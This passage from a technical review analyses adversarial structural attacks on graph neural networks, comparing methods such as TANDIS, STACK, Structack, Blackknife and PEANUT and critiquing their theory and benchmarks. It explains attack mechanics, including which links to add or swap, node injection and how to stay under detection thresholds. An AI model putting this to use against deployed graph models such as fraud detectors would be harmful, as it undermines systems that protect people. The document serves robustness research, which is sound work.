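Random edits average 26.0%. Against Diffpool, a model that repeatedly merges nodes into clusters, STACK was barely better than random edits. These models break easily when a fifth of the links change, and the 29.5% is due more to this fragility than to STACK.

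The two tasks use different graphs, so no set of edits had to work for both. Sharma and colleagues tested more strictly whether the attacker needs to know the task by attacking three tasks on the same citation graphs.

It is also unclear whether STACK's results describe evasion or poisoning, because Xu and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the GCN or the graph classifiers after the edits. They must have retrained node2vec, since methods of this kind can produce vectors for an edited graph only by training again, as *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* explains. Label propagation has no trained weights, so the distinction hardly applies to it.

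Retraining the GCN on the edited graph can make a large difference to the measured loss. With one edit by GF-Attack, a GCN on CiteSeer lost 8.47 points if retrained and 4.14 if not. On Cora the losses were 5.56 and 4.76. Both are below the 7.60 in the original paper, one of several inconsistencies in GF-Attack's scores. STACK's 5.27% may therefore not be comparable with the result of an evasion attack.

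### Structack and the influence of low-degree nodes

GF-Attack and STACK require eigenvectors. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) studied how effective an attack could be using much simpler facts about the links, with no access to features, labels or the model. Its untargeted poisoning attack adds links between nodes that have few links and lie far apart.

The preference for poorly connected nodes, or nodes of low degree, comes from a short derivation. Without its non-linear function, a GCN with $K$ layers multiplies the features by its filter $K$ times. Information from a node $w$ reaches a node $u$ along every route of $K$ steps between them. Each step between nodes $a$ and $b$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{d_a d_b}$, where $d$ is the number of links plus one, and a step may also stay at the same node. Multiplying the weights along a route gives each intermediate node a factor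 of $1/d$, because it belongs to two steps, while the two ends contribute only a square root each. The influence of $w$'s features on $u$'s final vector is the sum over all routes:

$$\frac{\partial h_u^{(K)}}{\partial h_w^{(0)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_w}} \sum_{\text{routes}} \; \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{d_{v_i}}$$

The nodes $v_i$ are the intermediate stops. The factor in front gets smaller as $w$ has more links, so a neighbour with few links has more influence than one with many. GCNs divide by link counts to stop popular nodes from dominating, but Hussain and colleagues point out that this lets an attacker exploit the influence of nodes with few links.

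Suppose an attacker adds a false link to a paper that has four links. If the new neighbour had one link before, its features get a weight of 0.24 in the first layer. If it had 49 links, the weight is 0.06. After two layers, the weights are 0.12 and 0.01.

However, the derivation covers only the new neighbour's own features, and a false link also brings in the features of that neighbour's neighbours. If those nodes have four links each, the total weight arriving through the false link after two layers is about 0.18 when the new neighbour has few links and 0.19 when it is popular. A link to a popular paper could be just as misleading if that paper's neighbours are on the same wrong subject.

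An attacker who wants to lower accuracy everywhere has a simpler reason to choose nodes with few links, because a false link affects both of its ends. When the attacker joins two papers that had one link each, a third of each paper's first-layer mixture comes from the other, compared with about 2% if they had 49 links each.

Hussain and colleagues tested the rule by sorting nodes into ten groups by degree, adding random links between each pair of groups and training a GCN on the result. Accuracy was lowest when the added links joined two low-degree nodes. In a similar test, links between distant nodes did more damage than links between close ones. They had expected this because nearby nodes often belong to the same community and share a label. That reasoning depends on homophily and may fail on a graph where linked nodes usually have different labels.

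To add $k$ links, Structack takes the $2k$ least central nodes and splits them into two halves. A standard matching algorithm then pairs each node in one half with a node in the other, making the total similarity of the pairs as low as possible. On Cora, a budget of 5% of the links allows 253 false links, so 506 papers, about a fifth of the graph, get one each. Centrality can be a simple count of links or a more elaborate measure such as PageRank, and similarity can be based on distance, communities or the number of routes between two nodes. Hussain and colleagues tried 24 combinations and found no significant difference among the best seven. The choice of nodes mattered more than the pairing.

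The table shows the accuracy of a GCN trained on the attacked graph when the attack may change up to 5% of the links. The competing attacks DICE, Metattack and PGD use labels, and PGD also uses the victim model's parameters.

| Attack | CiteSeer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Random added links | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Structack, best seven versions | 71.3–71.9 | 78.4–79.0 | 80.1–80.5 | 75.3–78.9 |
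| DICE | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
| PGD | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 |

On Cora-ML and Polblogs, an attacker who sees only links does about as well as one who also has labels and features. On Cora, the gap is a few points. On CiteSeer, Structack has almost no effect, while PGD lowers the model's accuracy by eight points. How much labels and parameters help an attacker therefore varies from graph to graph, even among citation graphs.

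Structack is fast. On PubMed, the fastest of its best versions took under two minutes, while PGD took about 26 hours. But Structack can be detected because it changes the number of links of so many poorly connected nodes. In the statistical test that Hussain and colleagues used, it goes unnoticed on Cora only if the false links amount to no more than 0.75% or 1% of the graph's links, depending on the version. That is at most 50 false links, whereas the accuracy figures above are for attacks with 253. Hussain and colleagues also concede that real attackers may not be able to link any two nodes they choose.

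### Spectral distance and contrastive losses

*Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (2021) introduced SPAC, which also aims to change the eigenvalues as much as possible. It works with the graph Laplacian, a matrix that contains the same information as the filter. For the GCN's filter $S$, the normalised Laplacian is $I - S$, so each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $1-\lambda$. SPAC directly maximises the distance between the spectra of the original and edited graphs, whereas GF-Attack's objective combines the low-rank part of the spectrum with the features. SPAC is therefore closely related to STACK.

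An attacker can also avoid using labels by relying on the loss from contrastive learning, which trains a GNN to give a node similar vectors in two randomly altered copies of the graph and to give different nodes different vectors. The attacker trains such a network on the visible graph, then changes links to increase its loss. This requires no labels or queries, but the attacker has to pick an architecture for the stand-in network, and the damage may not transfer to the victim model.

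### Blackknife: a narrow view of the graph

All the attacks above assume a good view of the graph, which is doubtful for something like a bank's lending network. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Blackknife*, restrict the attacker to the links that end at the targets. They study heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of node and link, such as authors, papers and conferences. (The word is unrelated to heterophily.)

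Gao and colleagues call their setting strict black-box, because the attacker never sees the victim's architecture, parameters or answers. In the scheme of Xu and colleagues it would not qualify, since the attacker has labels. A Blackknife attacker knows:

- the links of each target and their types, but no other links of the nodes at the far end
- the true label of every target
- the features of the targets, their neighbours and a limited pool of nodes available for new links

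The attacker trains a small surrogate network on the targets' links and labels. Each edit replaces one of a target's links with another of the same type, so the target keeps the same number of links. For each target, the attacker gives every possible edit a number between 0 and 1, so that links can be partly present, adjusts these numbers step by step to make the surrogate favour a wrong label, and then rounds them to whole edits. To discourage suspicious edits, the attack adds one penalty when the new neighbour's features resemble the target's less than the old neighbour's did, and another when a classifier can tell the altered surroundings from genuine ones.

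Gao and colleagues tested Blackknife on three graphs and five victim models, without retraining the models. One swap made the models misclassify 24% to 58% of the targets they had classified correctly, and three swaps made them misclassify 54% to 84%. Blackknife beat three rival attacks in 41 of 45 comparisons, even though some of the rivals have access to the whole graph. Three optimised swaps did better than three random ones by 24 to 53 percentage points, which implies that random swaps caused errors on roughly a third to two fifths of the targets.

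These success rates are high for an attacker who sees so little, but having labels is an advantage. Some attackers would have a few. Fraudsters, for example, know which of their own accounts are fraudulent. But the surrogate also needs examples with other labels, and in the experiments it learned from a tenth of all the papers, films or authors to be classified. The attack is also tied to a task, because a surrogate trained with research fields as labels can predict only research fields.

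### PEANUT: new nodes instead of new links

An outsider often cannot change links between other people's accounts but can open new accounts. In *PEANUT*, Kohli and Sikdar (2026) study attacks that add new nodes to the graph, known as node injection. The attacker needs no labels, parameters or training data, but needs one query that returns the model's output for every node, such as the scores for each label. Kohli and Sikdar describe the attack on node-level tasks as "strictly black-box", but Xu and colleagues' definition of a strict attacker allows no queries.

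The attack requires no search. For a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function, injected nodes with empty features change the outputs by $S_v S_v^{\top} H$, where $H = X\Theta$ and $S_v$ contains the weights of the links between real and injected nodes. Kohli and Sikdar prove that, if the sum of the squared weights is fixed, the change is largest when the weights are proportional to the dominant eigenvector of $HH^{\top}$, which has one entry for each real node.

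The attacker cannot compute $H$ without the learned weights $\Theta$, so PEANUT uses the model's output $Z$ instead. The argument for this step is weak because it treats an upper bound as an equality, which holds only if $H$ has rank one, meaning that all nodes follow a single pattern, so experiments are needed to show whether the substitution works. The table shows how many points of accuracy an SGC model lost on Cora, where it scored 86.9% before the attack.

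| Nodes injected | Random weights | Best earlier injection attack | PEANUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (1%) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 135 (5%) | 33.3 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| 270 (10%) | 56.4 | 37.9 | 58.7 |

PEANUT is very effective with many injected nodes but does almost no damage with few. Random weights work almost as well as those from the eigenvector, so most of the damage comes from what the attacker is allowed to do. The attacker has unusual freedom to give links any weight between 0 and 1 and to link each injected node weakly to more than half the graph. On a social network, a user could hardly create the equivalent, a new account with a thousand very weak friendships.

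The attack is better suited to tasks where weighted links are a normal part of the input, such as traffic forecasting. It also exposes a flaw in software. When Kohli and Sikdar let the attacker write directly into the normalised matrix, two injected nodes lowered the model's accuracy on Cora by 59 points. They recommend that programs check the matrices they receive, which would prevent the most severe damage.

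### Distortion against spectral change

The theorems behind these attacks do not show whether neighbourhood distortion is a better or worse objective than spectral change. Sharma et al. proved that distortion is hard to maximise, while Chang et al. and Xu et al. proved bounds on changes to the filter. No result connects either quantity to the number of wrong predictions.

A general ranking is unlikely, because each measure can be zero when the other is not. Suppose a graph contains two identical groups of ten papers, with every paper linked to all others in its group. A target has a single link, to a paper in one group. If the attacker moves this link to a paper in the other group, the target's two-hop neighbourhood changes completely, and distortion is $20/21$. The new graph has the same shape as the old one, so its eigenvalues are the same and STACK's score for the pair of edits is zero.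 If the groups are on different subjects, the classifier would probably misclassify the target.

The opposite happens when the attacker adds the link $t$–$w$ to the path $t$–$u$–$w$. Distortion is zero because all three nodes were already within two hops of the target $t$. But the eigenvalues of STACK's filter change from 1, 1/2 and −1/6 to 1, 0 and 0, which gives a score of about 0.13 for $k=1$. The edit also changes the target's vector, since $w$ is now a direct neighbour.

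These examples suggest that distortion is better suited to moving one chosen node and spectral change to degrading a whole graph. Their inventors use them this way, except in GF-Attack. The experimental evidence is limited. TANDIS did more damage than GF-Attack in 27 of 40 comparisons on node classification, but GF-Attack is a weak spectral attack if STACK's results are right, and Xu and colleagues did not compare STACK with TANDIS. A fair test would use the same targets, permitted links and greedy search for both STACK's objective and the Jaccard distance.

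The attacks differ in more than their objectives, as the following table shows:

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Permitted edits | Objective | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANDIS | links and features | add or delete links at the target | distortion of the target's neighbourhood | greedy, with a trained network |
| GF-Attack | links, features and, in the original version, the family of model | add or delete links at the target | larger values for the smallest eigenvalues of the filter | score each link once, take the top ones |
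| STACK | all links | add or delete any links | change in the eigenvalues of a generic filter | greedy over sampled pairs, with updates and restarts |
| Structack | all links | add any links | low centrality and low similarity of the linked nodes | sort the nodes, then match them in pairs |
| Blackknife | targets' links and labels, some features | swap links at the target | wrong label from a surrogate | gradient steps, then rounding |
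| PEANUT | the model's output for every node, from one query | inject nodes with weighted links | change in the model's output | direct calculation from one eigenvector |

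## Why the same edits harm different models and tasks

TANDIS makes the same edits whatever the victim, yet they lower the accuracy of five models and three tasks. Sharma and colleagues leave the reason as a question for future work, but their case for neighbourhood distortion relies on an argument with three steps:

1. A model's prediction for a node depends on the node's vector.
2. The vector depends on the node's neighbourhood.
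3. An edit that changes the neighbourhood therefore changes the vector, and with it the prediction.

Steps 1 and 2 are true by design for a GCN, GraphSAGE or GAT, but step 3 does not follow. If a node's vector depends on its neighbourhood, some changes to the neighbourhood alter the vector, but not necessarily all of them. Sharma and colleagues support step 3 by pointing out that nodes with similar neighbourhoods have similar vectors. The attacker needs the converse, that a node whose neighbourhood becomes different gets a different vector. This routinely fails in a good classifier. The neighbourhoods of Cora's 2,708 papers vary widely, but training pushes the model to give all papers on the same subject similar outputs.

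### Models that use position

P-GNN needs a separate argument because it uses distances to anchor nodes instead of gathering information hop by hop. Sharma and colleagues claim that nearby nodes share neighbours. This relies on clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other, which is usually high in real graphs. They conclude that vectors also reflect neighbourhoods in position-aware models such as P-GNN.

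They do not measure clustering in their three citation graphs, though it affects what a large distortion means. If all the nodes in a group are linked to each other and to nothing else, they have identical neighbourhoods, so a large distortion means that the target has left the group. At the opposite extreme, in a tree where every node has four links, two linked nodes share 8 of their 26 combined two-hop neighbours, a Jaccard distance of 0.69. A target that moved into its neighbour's position would therefore have a highly distorted neighbourhood, even though its distance to any anchor would change by at most one link.

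Where clustering is high, the argument may apply better to P-GNN than to a GCN, because P-GNN is designed to give different vectors to nodes at different positions in the graph. That would fit P-GNN's very large drop in accuracy on Cora, but not the much smaller drop on CiteSeer.

### Distortion without error, and error without distortion

Distortion and error can differ greatly, even in a very simple classifier. Suppose every node has a score of +1 or −1. The classifier averages the scores of a node and its neighbours, and predicts "positive" if the average is above zero and "negative" if below. The table shows what happens to two positive nodes, one with three neighbours (+1, +1, −1) and one with 30 (22 positive and 8 negative). Distortion is calculated for $k=1$.

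| Target | Added neighbours | Distortion | Average before | Average after | Prediction flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 neighbours | three −1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.14 | yes |
| 3 neighbours | three +1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.71 | no |
| 30 neighbours | sixteen −1 | 0.34 | 0.48 | −0.02 | yes |
| 30 neighbours | sixteen +1 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.66 | no |

An attacker must add at least three and sixteen −1 neighbours, respectively, to flip these predictions. Adding the same number of +1 neighbours causes the same distortion but makes the correct prediction more secure. Distortion alone is therefore not enough to cause an error. An attacker could link the smaller node to a hundred +1 neighbours, for a distortion of 0.96, and the prediction would still be correct.

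Distortion is not necessary for harm either. Suppose a +1 target has one neighbour $u$, also +1, and $u$ is linked to three −1 nodes that are linked to each other. If the attacker links the target to those three nodes, its two-hop neighbourhood still has the same five members, so distortion is zero for $k=2$. But the average over the target and its neighbours falls from 1 to −0.2. Averaging twice, as a two-layer network roughly does, still gives a drop, from 0.4 to −0.2.

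Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, give a general formula for the number of edits required. To a first approximation, the smallest budget that flips node $i$ is

$$b_i = \frac{m_i}{\kappa_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the margin, the distance from the node's vector to the decision boundary, and $\kappa_i$ is how far one unit of budget moves the vector towards that boundary. In the example, the margins are 2 and 15 if one measures them by the sum of the scores. A −1 neighbour moves the sum one unit towards the boundary, and one more such neighbour carries it across. A +1 neighbour moves it one unit away. Both $m_i$ and $\kappa_i$ depend on the model and the task, and distortion contains neither.

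Distortion probably works as often as it does because of homophily. If seven subjects are equally common, a randomly chosen new neighbour has a different subject from the target six times out of seven. The new neighbour's own neighbours mostly share its subject, so a single link can bring many nodes with the same wrong label into the target's neighbourhood.

There is weak evidence for this. On Cora, Sharma and colleagues ranked possible edits by the distortion they cause, and found a correlation of −0.20 between distortion and the similarity of the two papers' words. Edits that distort more tend slightly to join less similar papers.

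The same test showed a correlation of −0.15 with the new neighbour's number of links. This is odd, because almost all possible edits are additions, and connecting to a node with many links usually brings in more nodes, which raises the Jaccard distance more. Sharma and colleagues presumably measured their smooth score instead of the Jaccard distance. If so, TANDIS may maximise something quite different from the neighbourhood distortion in the argument for transfer.

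### What the spectral explanation predicts

A rival explanation is that many models share the same underlying mathematics. If several models mix features with filters built from the same links, an edit that shifts the eigenvalues of one filter should disturb the others too. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* offers this as the theoretical explanation, missing from earlier work, of why attacks transfer.

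The two explanations lead to different predictions about P-GNN, which has no filter of this kind. The spectral explanation therefore gives no reason to expect that edits chosen for their effect on eigenvalues would harm it. With ten edits on Cora, TANDIS did more than twice as much damage to P-GNN as the spectral GF-Attack. This result favours the neighbourhood explanation, but on CiteSeer GF-Attack did more damage than TANDIS.

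Neither explanation accounts for why GraphSAGE lost far less accuracy than the GCN to one TANDIS edit on Cora. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from those of its neighbours, so a false neighbour cannot dilute the paper's own word features, which may explain the difference.

*Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* shows that changing a graph's eigenvalues can make a model less accurate. When the attack changed 5% of Cora's links after training, a GCN's error rate rose from 18.4% to 22.0%, while random changes raised it to 18.9%. But all the attacked models were two-layer GCNs, so the experiment does not test transfer between models.

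Larger spectral changes need not be more harmful. Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, compared several ways of deleting 10% of Cora's links. They measured each change by its operator norm, which is the most that the change in the adjacency matrix can stretch any pattern of node values. Deletions by PR-BCD, an attack designed to cause errors, had the smallest norm:

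| Deleted links | Operator norm of the change |
|---|---|
| Chosen by PR-BCD | 3.77 |
| Random | 4.23 |
| Between many pairs of nodes' shortest routes (high betweenness) | 7.50 |
| In the densely linked core | 9.20 |

The norm is larger when edits share a node. Deleting 16 links from one node gives a norm of 4, while deleting 16 links that have no nodes in common gives a norm of 1, even though it directly affects 32 nodes instead of 17. This is only indirect evidence against the spectral attacks, because they maximise shifts in eigenvalues rather than this norm.

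### Bounds on how far a vector can move

Stability theory studies how much edits can change a model's vectors, whatever the task. Most of its results are upper bounds. For example, *ASEHybrid* (2026) bounds the change in a GCN-style filter by a constant times $K/\tilde{d}_{\min}$, where $K$ is the number of edited links and $\tilde{d}_{\min}$ is one plus the smallest number of links any node has. The bound assumes that the largest and smallest link counts are not too far apart.

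Gany and colleagues asked whether such bounds are any better than a trivial one, the greatest possible distance between any two outputs of the model. For a GIN with $L$ layers, their bound is tighter exactly when

$$\delta < \frac{2(1+d_{\max})}{L}$$

where $\delta$ is the operator norm of the change and $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of links of any node. (This is for a GIN with $\epsilon=0$.) On Cora, where $d_{\max}$ is 168, the bound for two layers and random deletions is only 2.5% of the trivial one. For a GAT, the bound is never better than the trivial one, because the proof assumes that attention shifts as much as possible at every node whose neighbourhood changes.

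Upper bounds may reassure a defender, but they cannot show that an attack will work. An attacker would need a lower bound, which guarantees that edits move the vector by at least some amount. Neighbourhoods alone cannot provide that guarantee. If a model adds up the features of a node's neighbours, replacing neighbour $v$ with $v'$ changes the target's sum by $x_{v'} - x_v$, where $x$ is a node's features. The change is zero if the two nodes have the same features, as when they are papers containing the same words.

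In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive an exact formula for how features affect the change in output when a model consists only of a graph filter. The expected squared change is $\operatorname{tr}(E K E^{\top})$, where $E$ is the change in the filter and $K$ records how strongly the features of each pair of nodes are correlated. For networks with several layers, they prove only an upper bound.

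Zhang and colleagues built an attack, Prob-PGD, that maximises this quantity without labels or a task. They compared it with random edits and with an attack that maximises the worst-case change. The table shows how far each attack moved the vectors, then the model's accuracy after the attack. MUTAG is a set of 188 molecules in two classes. The "GIN" is a simplified version.

| Data and model | Accuracy before | Random edits | Worst-case attack | Prob-PGD |
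|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 70.0 | 2.2 / 73.2 | 2.0 / 69.2 | 3.1 / 42.9 |
| MUTAG, GIN | 82.9 | 28.6 / 70.5 | 37.5 / 76.3 | 96.3 / 76.6 |
| Cora, GCN | 80.1 | 93 / 78.3 | 97 / 78.5 | 106 / 77.9 |
| Cora, GIN | 74.9 | 974 / 71.8 | 16,901 / 73.8 | 43,565 / 56.7 |

Prob-PGD moved the vectors furthest in all nine of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons and did the most damage in eight, so movement is a useful but unreliable guide to harm. On Cora, the worst-case attack moved the GIN's vectors 17 times as far as random edits did but reduced its accuracy less. On MUTAG, Prob-PGD moved them more than three times as far as random edits did, and again left accuracy higher. The GIN's results on MUTAG vary by five to eight points between trained models, so the reversal there could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra movement did extra harm.

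Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, prove lower bounds of roughly the kind an attacker needs. The bounds have the form $c\,d^{\alpha}$ and apply to the typical distance between a network's outputs for two graphs, averaged over random weights. Here $d$ is the distance between the graphs and $c$ is a positive constant. The best exponent $\alpha$ is 1. For networks that add up neighbours' vectors and use the ReLU function, the exponent is at least 2.5 with two layers and 3.5 with four. If two graphs are 0.1 apart, $d^{\alpha}$ is then at most about 0.003 with two layers and 0.0003 with four. These networks can tell the graphs apart in principle, but their outputs may be almost identical.

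These lower bounds apply to whole graphs and random weights, whereas TANDIS changes one node's neighborhood and attacks a trained model. The bounds also cover only whether outputs differ, and a different output is not necessarily a wrong prediction.

### The choice of surrogate network

Sharma and colleagues infer from the GIN's expressive power that it is the best network for scoring distortion when the victim is unknown. They tested this by replacing the GIN with a less expressive network, a GCN, trained in the same way, then attacking node classification on Cora. The GCN's vectors reduced accuracy more for victims that gather information hop by hop, while the GIN's vectors worked better against P-GNN. This is nearly the reverse of what the theory suggests, since the theory covers the hop-by-hop models but not P-GNN. The test used only one graph and one task, so the pattern may not be general.

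The inference fails because a good surrogate should respond to the same changes as the victim, but a GIN may also respond to changes that the victim ignores. Suppose a +1 node has three +1 neighbours and the attacker adds four more. The sum of the scores doubles from 4 to 8, but the average is still 1. A surrogate that adds could rate this edit highly, although the edit has no effect on a victim that averages. The bounds of Davidson and Dym suggest a further problem. Because a GIN adds, it may give nearly identical vectors to surroundings that another model separates clearly.

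The GIN is still a reasonable surrogate for an attacker who fears the victim might be a P-GNN. But the ablation also counts against the claim that hiding the model adds no security, because an attacker who knew the victim was a GCN could do more damage by switching surrogates, as Sharma and colleagues recommend.

### How much of an attack the graph determines

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive an explicit condition for transfer between models. Their theorem is about changes to nodes' features, not links, and assumes a GCN without its non-linear function. The most damaging change is

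$$\Delta X = \sqrt{\gamma}\; v\, w^{\top}$$

where $\gamma$ is the budget. The vector $v$ has one entry per node, proportional to the square root of the node's number of links plus one. The vector $w$ is the combination of features to which the model's learned weights respond most strongly. An attacker can compute $v$ from the graph, and it suits every model of this kind. The attack transfers to the extent that the models also share $w$.

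On graphs with continuous features, edits made for a GCN were 97% to 104% as effective against four other architectures as against the GCN itself. Mafi and colleagues claim near-perfect transfer only for such graphs, not for graphs with binary features, such as Cora's word lists.

A strict black-box attacker would have $v$ but not $w$. When Mafi and colleagues replaced either vector with random values, the damage fell by a factor of four to five on graphs with continuous features, and to the level of random edits on graphs with binary ones. Knowing only the graph therefore gives an attacker little help in changing features. This work has no equivalent theorem for links, but the success of TANDIS suggests that the graph alone helps more with changing those.

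Tests of whether edits made for one model also harm others have had mixed results. In 2024 experiments on several classic GNNs, *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* found that such edits generally transferred poorly to other architectures, except when they were made for a GAT. But Kumar and Mishra found that link edits made for a GCN did substantial damage to OpenGraph, a "graph foundation model" trained to work on many kinds of graph. Those edits did more damage than the attack they had designed for OpenGraph.

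Kumar and Mishra also measured what an attacker gives up to make an attack transfer. They studied models that place text from different graphs in a shared space, and looked for a single shift of the nodes' vectors that would cause errors on Cora. An unrestricted shift spoiled 76% of the correct predictions on Cora but only 6% on PubMed, no better than a random shift. When they restricted the search to 16 directions shared by the two graphs, the figures were 51% and 22%. An attack that ignores the specifics of its target model may likewise be weaker against any one model but transfer better to others. The comparison is only suggestive, because a real attacker cannot shift the vectors directly.

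### No guarantee for an unknown task

None of these results guarantees harm to an unknown task, and a guarantee for every task is impossible. Suppose two papers both have the vector (1, 4). One model predicts a paper's subject from the sign of the first number, and another predicts a link between two papers if the dot product of their vectors is positive. An edit that changes the target paper's vector to (−1, 4) changes its predicted subject, but the dot product is 15, so the second model still predicts the link. An edit that changes the vector to (1, −4) instead makes the dot product −15, which removes the predicted link but doesn't change the predicted subject.

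Suppose a task has two labels and its decision boundary is a randomly oriented plane through the origin. If an edit turns the target's vector by an angle $\theta$, the chance that the boundary falls between the old and new vectors is $\theta/180°$. A turn of 18 degrees would flip the prediction in one such task in ten, and a turn of 90 degrees would flip it in half of them. An attacker who turns a vector by a large angle can therefore expect to flip many predictions without knowing what they are.

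The three tasks in the TANDIS experiments are closely related. They are to predict a paper's subject, whether it shares that subject with another paper, and which papers it cites, all of which depend heavily on which community of the citation graph the paper belongs to. Edits that move the paper to another community could easily spoil all three predictions. The same edits might do little harm to a model that predicts something less closely tied to those communities, such as the paper's length.

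## Independent benchmarks and doubts about the tests

How harmful an attack looks depends partly on which nodes the researchers attack and how they train the victim model. In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues re-ran several well-known attacks under a single procedure to see how much such choices matter. Almost all of these were grey-box attacks that rely on real labels. They did not test TANDIS, so their benchmark can't confirm or refute its results, but it does help in judging how far to trust the kind of tests that produced them.

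### The benchmark

The study used 453,461 training runs, more than three quarters of them to find good settings for the models. It covers seven attacks, including a simple rule that Ngo and colleagues devised as a baseline. FGA, PGD and PR-BCD follow the gradients of a surrogate GCN. Nettack scores every candidate link on a surrogate, GOttack narrows the candidates first, and SGA uses only the part of the graph around the target.

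The six graphs are Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, Chameleon, Squirrel and OGB-arXiv. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous graphs of linked Wikipedia pages, and OGB-arXiv is a citation graph of 169,343 computer science papers. The undefended victim models are GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which combines several ways of pooling the neighbours' vectors.

On all graphs but the largest, Ngo and colleagues split the nodes at random five times and trained each victim three times per split. They chose the victim's settings by its accuracy on validation nodes, in the GCN's case from 2,187 combinations. They then attacked 50 correctly classified nodes with budgets of one to five edits:

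- the 10 with the most links and the 10 with the fewest
- the 10 with the largest margin and the 10 with the smallest, where the margin is the gap between the model's score for the right label and its highest score for a wrong one
- 10 random nodes

The score is the percentage of these nodes whose prediction flips. The table gives the results for one edit in the evasion setting.

| One edit against a GCN | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
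|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 13.2 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 21.9 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 23.5 | 34.3 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 13.3 | 23.5 |

### Well-connected nodes

Most earlier papers copied their choice of targets from Nettack's original test, which used 10 nodes with large margins, 10 with small margins and 20 random ones. On a sparse graph, such a sample contains few high-degree nodes, which Ngo and colleagues found much harder to attack. Even without a defence, the models misclassified only 5% to 28% of high-degree nodes in the citation graphs.

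A breakdown by number of links shows the same pattern. The rates are averages for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD against the four undefended models. Ngo and colleagues don't give the budget, but the rates look too high for a single edit.

| Links of the target | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
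| 12 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The decline is uneven beyond eight links, where the standard deviations are often as large as the rates. The overall trend is expected from the arithmetic of a GNN layer, because five edits can replace all the neighbours of a paper with four links but change only a tenth of the links of a node with 50.

Including targets chosen by degree lowered the attacks' measured success by about 7 percentage points on Cora and CiteSeer and 15 on PubMed. The TANDIS averages may therefore overstate the danger to hubs, but this is little reassurance to operators worried about new accounts, which start with few links.

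### Tuned and untuned victims

Many papers fix the victim's settings in advance instead of tuning them. Ngo and colleagues found that tuning changed an attack's success rate by between −16.4 and +19.1 percentage points, with an average absolute change of 5.2 points. Tuned models were usually easier to attack on Cora and CiteSeer, but on PubMed they were sometimes harder, especially GraphSAGE. So one can't assume that a poorly tuned victim makes an attack look stronger than it is.

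Sharma and colleagues do not mention tuning their victim models. In 23 of their 40 comparisons on Cora and CiteSeer, TANDIS and GF-Attack differ by less than those 5.2 points. Tuning might have shifted both results in the same direction, since both attacks were tested on the same models, but it can also change which attack performs better. In the benchmark, tuning GIN and GraphSAGE moved one attack's average rank by almost three places out of seven.

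GraphSAGE was the hardest undefended model to attack in the benchmark, and it also lost the least accuracy to TANDIS on Cora at every budget.

### A simple rule that needs no model

The baseline by Ngo and colleagues, L¹D-RND, works as follows:

1. Toss a coin to decide whether to add or delete a link at the target.
2. To add a link, draw a random sample of nodes that are not neighbours of the target, and link the target to the one with the most links.
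3. To delete a link, draw a random sample of the target's original neighbours. For each, add up the sizes of all feature values of that neighbour and the nodes linked to it, and cut the link to the neighbour with the largest total.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Ngo and colleagues offer this rule as a sanity check for more elaborate attacks. It uses only links and features, with no model, labels, queries or task, so it is also a strict black-box attack, the only one in the benchmark. It assumes the same knowledge as TANDIS.

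Against undefended models on citation graphs, the rule ranked last on average. Its single edits flipped 30% to 44% as many GCN predictions as the best attack's did. It did better against defended models, scoring highest in 19 of 45 evasion settings (three defences, three citation graphs and five budgets). If all seven attacks were equally good, each would come first in six or seven settings.

That count overstates the rule's strength. Where a defence reduces every attack to a few per cent, as GNNGuard does, chance largely decides which one comes first. Many of the wins also seem to come from a single defence, GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data. Against GRAND, the rule came first in 26 of 30 evasion and poisoning settings. More likely, attacks optimised on an undefended surrogate lose much of their advantage when the victim works differently.

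The rule is also a natural baseline for neighbourhood distortion. Linking a target to a hub usually distorts its two-hop neighbourhood a great deal, so step 2 is a crude way to maximise distortion without training a network. The drops in a GCN's accuracy from a single TANDIS edit (19.2% to 41.6%) are well above the rule's rates in the table. But the two were tested on different victims and targets, so nobody knows how much of that lead would remain in a direct comparison. Running the rule on the TANDIS victims would be easy, as it takes less than two seconds for 50 PubMed papers.

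### Heterophilous graphs

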